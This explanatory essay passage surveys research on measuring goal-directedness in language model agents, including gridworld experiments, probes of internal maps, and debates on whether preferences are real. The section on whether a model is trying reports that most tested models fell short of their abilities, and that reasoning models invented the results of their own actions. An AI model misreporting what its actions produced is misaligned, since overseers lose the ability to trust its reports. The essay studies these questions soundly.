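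In theory, experiments of this kind can identify an agent's goal under strong assumptions, according to work by Amin and Singh cited in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The agent has to maximise its utility perfectly, see everything relevant and generalise perfectly to new surroundings, and the experimenter has to be able to design those surroundings. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. They also cite a proof that an agent's mistaken beliefs about the world limit what anyone can infer about its goals. For example, someone who walks past a cheap café to an expensive one may not care about money, or may not know the prices.

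In their own experiment, they asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was heading for the goal square and not, say, for the top right-hand corner. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal every time.

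The researchers then removed the door but left the now useless key. The model still picked it up in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The goal in the prompt did not predict this. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who had only seen the model on grids with doors could not have told whether it picked up the key just to open the door.

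### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a numerical measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In their example, a mouse starts between two places that might have cheese, sees which one does, and moves left or right.

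A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, but a real mouse sometimes does. The researchers therefore consider every level of competence a cheese-seeker might have. If action d leads to an outcome with utility U(d), they predict that the mouse will take it with probability

P(d) = exp(β × U(d)) / Σ exp(β × U(d′))

where the sum runs over all the actions it could take. When β is 0, the mouse moves at random, and as β rises it gets the cheese more reliably. Give getting the cheese a utility of 1 and missing it −1. If β is ln 3, or about 1.1, the formula gives 3 / (3 + 1/3) = 0.9, so the mouse should reach the cheese nine times out of ten.

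The score uses whichever β fits the mouse best and measures how much better the resulting predictions are than chance. With two actions, if the mouse goes to the cheese in a share p of trials, its score in bits per trial is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

When p is 0.9, this comes to 1 − 0.137 − 0.332, or about 0.53.

| Share of trials in which the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
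| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figure for the 80% mouse is 0.19.) Each bit doubles the strength of the evidence. If the mouse goes to the cheese in nine trials out of ten, its total is 5.3 bits, so the cheese-seeking description gives those ten results about 40 times the probability that coin-tossing does.

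A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores as highly as one that seeks it 90% of the time. The researchers note that the score could be made negative for the mouse that avoids it. That would separate these two mice, but not a competent mouse that loves cheese from a perverse one that hates cheese but seeks it anyway, because both go to the same places.

Shah's recipe would get a perfect score if the mouse's own movements could count as its goal, because any system that never acts at random scores perfectly for the goal of moving exactly as it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals only over chosen features of the world, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For the same reason, they do not think scoring a language model for goals about the text it writes would be informative. Another way to avoid the problem is to penalise complicated goals. *Towards Measuring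 Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a system's behaviour is close to the best possible for many sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few situations.

A high score is evidence of a goal, not a measure of how strong that goal is. In a simulated world with a cliff, the researchers gradually enlarged the target from one square to four. The agent followed the best possible policy each time, but its score fell because a larger target is easier to hit by chance. A system may also score low because the researchers left its goal out of the ones they tested. If the cheese is always under a lamp, a mouse that seeks light will score high for seeking cheese until someone moves the lamp.

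A high score shows that an attributed goal helps predict behaviour, but not that the system wants that goal for its own sake. This limit also matters for the orthogonality thesis, which is about final goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later result only through an earlier one, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier one. A mouse that can get cheese only by pressing a lever will score at least as highly for pressing the lever as for getting the cheese, even though the lever is only a means.

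*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this measure and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on what researchers decide to count, but speed also depends on what it is measured against, and people who agree on that get the same answer. Once researchers have agreed to count cheese, it is a matter of fact whether the goal of getting it predicts the mouse's behavior better than chance.

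### Whether a model is trying

A mouse with a bad sense of smell would get a low score however much it wanted the cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate effort from ability by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

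For example, a model might be asked to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 cm on average, and making full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm. If the model's towers average 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

To estimate what a model could achieve, the researchers tested it on parts of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, but the model could take any number of them. The researchers then simulated how tall its towers would be if it judged every block as accurately as it had in that test.

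They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2025, and most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and went ahead and built a poor tower. In a test on Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results but still left them well short of what it could have achieved. The order of the models was roughly the same on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each of them. (These models are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which kept inventing the results of their own actions.)

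GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so the scores did not simply follow ability. However, the scores concern how fully a model pursues a goal it has been given, while the orthogonality thesis is about which goals a model could have.

The method avoids the problem of the tea drinker by making an assumption about the planner, namely that a model's performance on a small task shows what it can do. A model that was equally careless on small and large tasks would therefore look fully committed to its goal. Everitt and colleagues also tested only the goals they gave the models. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal it picked up in training, such as finishing quickly.

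### Whether preferences are more than patterns of choice

Economists disagree about whether a preference is anything more than the choices that fit it. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) describes the two sides. Behaviourists treat preferences and beliefs as just ways of redescribing what people do, while mentalists treat them as real, like electrons, even though nobody can observe them directly. When Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, both sides can say that he wants coffee and believes the café has some. The behaviourist means that his choices fit a certain pattern, while the mentalist means that he is in a mental state that explains why he went.

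The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong form of behaviourism in 2008. They argued that economists should test theories only against people's choices, and that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, the competent and perverse descriptions of the tea drinker do not compete, because both imply the same choices. We would then not have to decide which description is correct, but there would also be no fact about which drink she would be happier with.

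Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. They point out that the evidence available to a science grows. The Higgs boson once seemed purely theoretical, but physicists have since found ways to detect it. Economists could likewise draw on what people say and on physiological evidence. Even if choices were the only evidence, economic theories could still be about something other than choices, just as archaeologists study broken pots to learn how people lived.

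Dietrich and List also don't think that a mentalist has to reduce preferences to brain processes. They regard the mind as a higher level of description than the brain. If they are right, a neural network could have a real preference without a separate component that stores it.

A behaviourist can answer the vacuity objection, since past choices often predict future ones. The orthogonality thesis fits more naturally with mentalism, because it requires a goal to stay the same while intelligence changes. A dim sand counter picks up grains by hand and a brilliant one designs machines, so they share almost no choices. A behaviourist could still say that both tend to bring about a more accurate count, but only if the dim one makes some progress. If it loses its place every time, a mentalist can say that it is trying to count, but a behaviourist has less behaviour to support that claim.

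### Looking inside the model

If preferences are real states of a system, researchers may find evidence of them inside it. Arghal and colleagues looked for such evidence in GPT-OSS-20B by recording the model's internal activity just before it began to reason about a grid. They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from this activity. Its predictions were correct about 70% of the time. The probe usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it located the walls less precisely.

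This gave them a rough map of what the model seemed to believe, and they could check its moves against both that map and the real grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal but wrong about where things were. Someone who looked only at its behaviour would have taken these moves as evidence that it was not pursuing the goal.

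Some of that agreement could be luck, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal. Agreement was as high as 88.4% on fairly open grids but only 37.4% in mazes. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the decoded map, perhaps because the researchers had to reduce a blurred position to a single square.

Finding a map inside the model does not show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues changed the internal activity to what it would have been if the model or the goal had been somewhere else. Changing a single layer, at the points in the text where the probe had read the map, had no effect on the model's moves. The intervention affected the moves only when they changed every layer at once, and only at certain other points in the text. They accept that they have not yet shown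 a causal link.

This kind of evidence could help distinguish a habit from a plan, since a system that stores a list of turns differs internally from one that searches a map for a route. It is less clear that a probe could identify what the system wants, because a system can represent something without wanting it. For example, a guard who wants to keep people away from a door and a person who wants to go through it both know where the door is.

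### Whether real preferences become more consistent

Inner preferences might also predict how an agent will change. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace returns to the creature that only twitches on the ground. If it has actual preferences, they may not favour that exact series of twitches. If it notices the conflict and can change itself, it will probably stop twitching and do something else.

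She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the couple who disagree will probably settle the matter eventually and drive off.

In her more realistic example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had for $5. An observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to become more consistent, and anyone who can reprogram it has a reason to make it more consistent. Consistent systems may also do better in competition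 with inconsistent ones.

Grace thinks that such changes usually leave an agent wanting roughly what it wanted before, but pursuing it with less waste. A program that would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. She doesn't know how strong the pressure toward consistency is, and notes that humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. The pressure also doesn't affect every odd preference. A program that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays has no conflict to resolve, though its owner may want to change it after it pays $15 for a ball he wouldn't have bought for $13.

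Commenting on the LessWrong copy of Grace's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that she had not explained what an inner preference is. In a footnote, she suggests that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this defines preferences by behaviour again. He compared utility to the health points in a computer game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people also die from enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

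Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that a theory of health points would greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said that it would not help anyone design an artificial liver, which requires knowing about cells and tissues. Similarly, utilities might help predict what a system will choose without explaining how it works. This seems true of the methods so far, which can show that a goal predicts a system's choices but reveal much less about how the system comes to pursue it.

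Shah also replied to Grace, agreeing that her argument makes sense for a system that already cares about something, though he did not know how strong the effect would be. But he found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, a program that answers questions in some field, would not care about anything. Such a system would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about agents that have final goals, but nobody could predict what it would do by attributing a goal to it.
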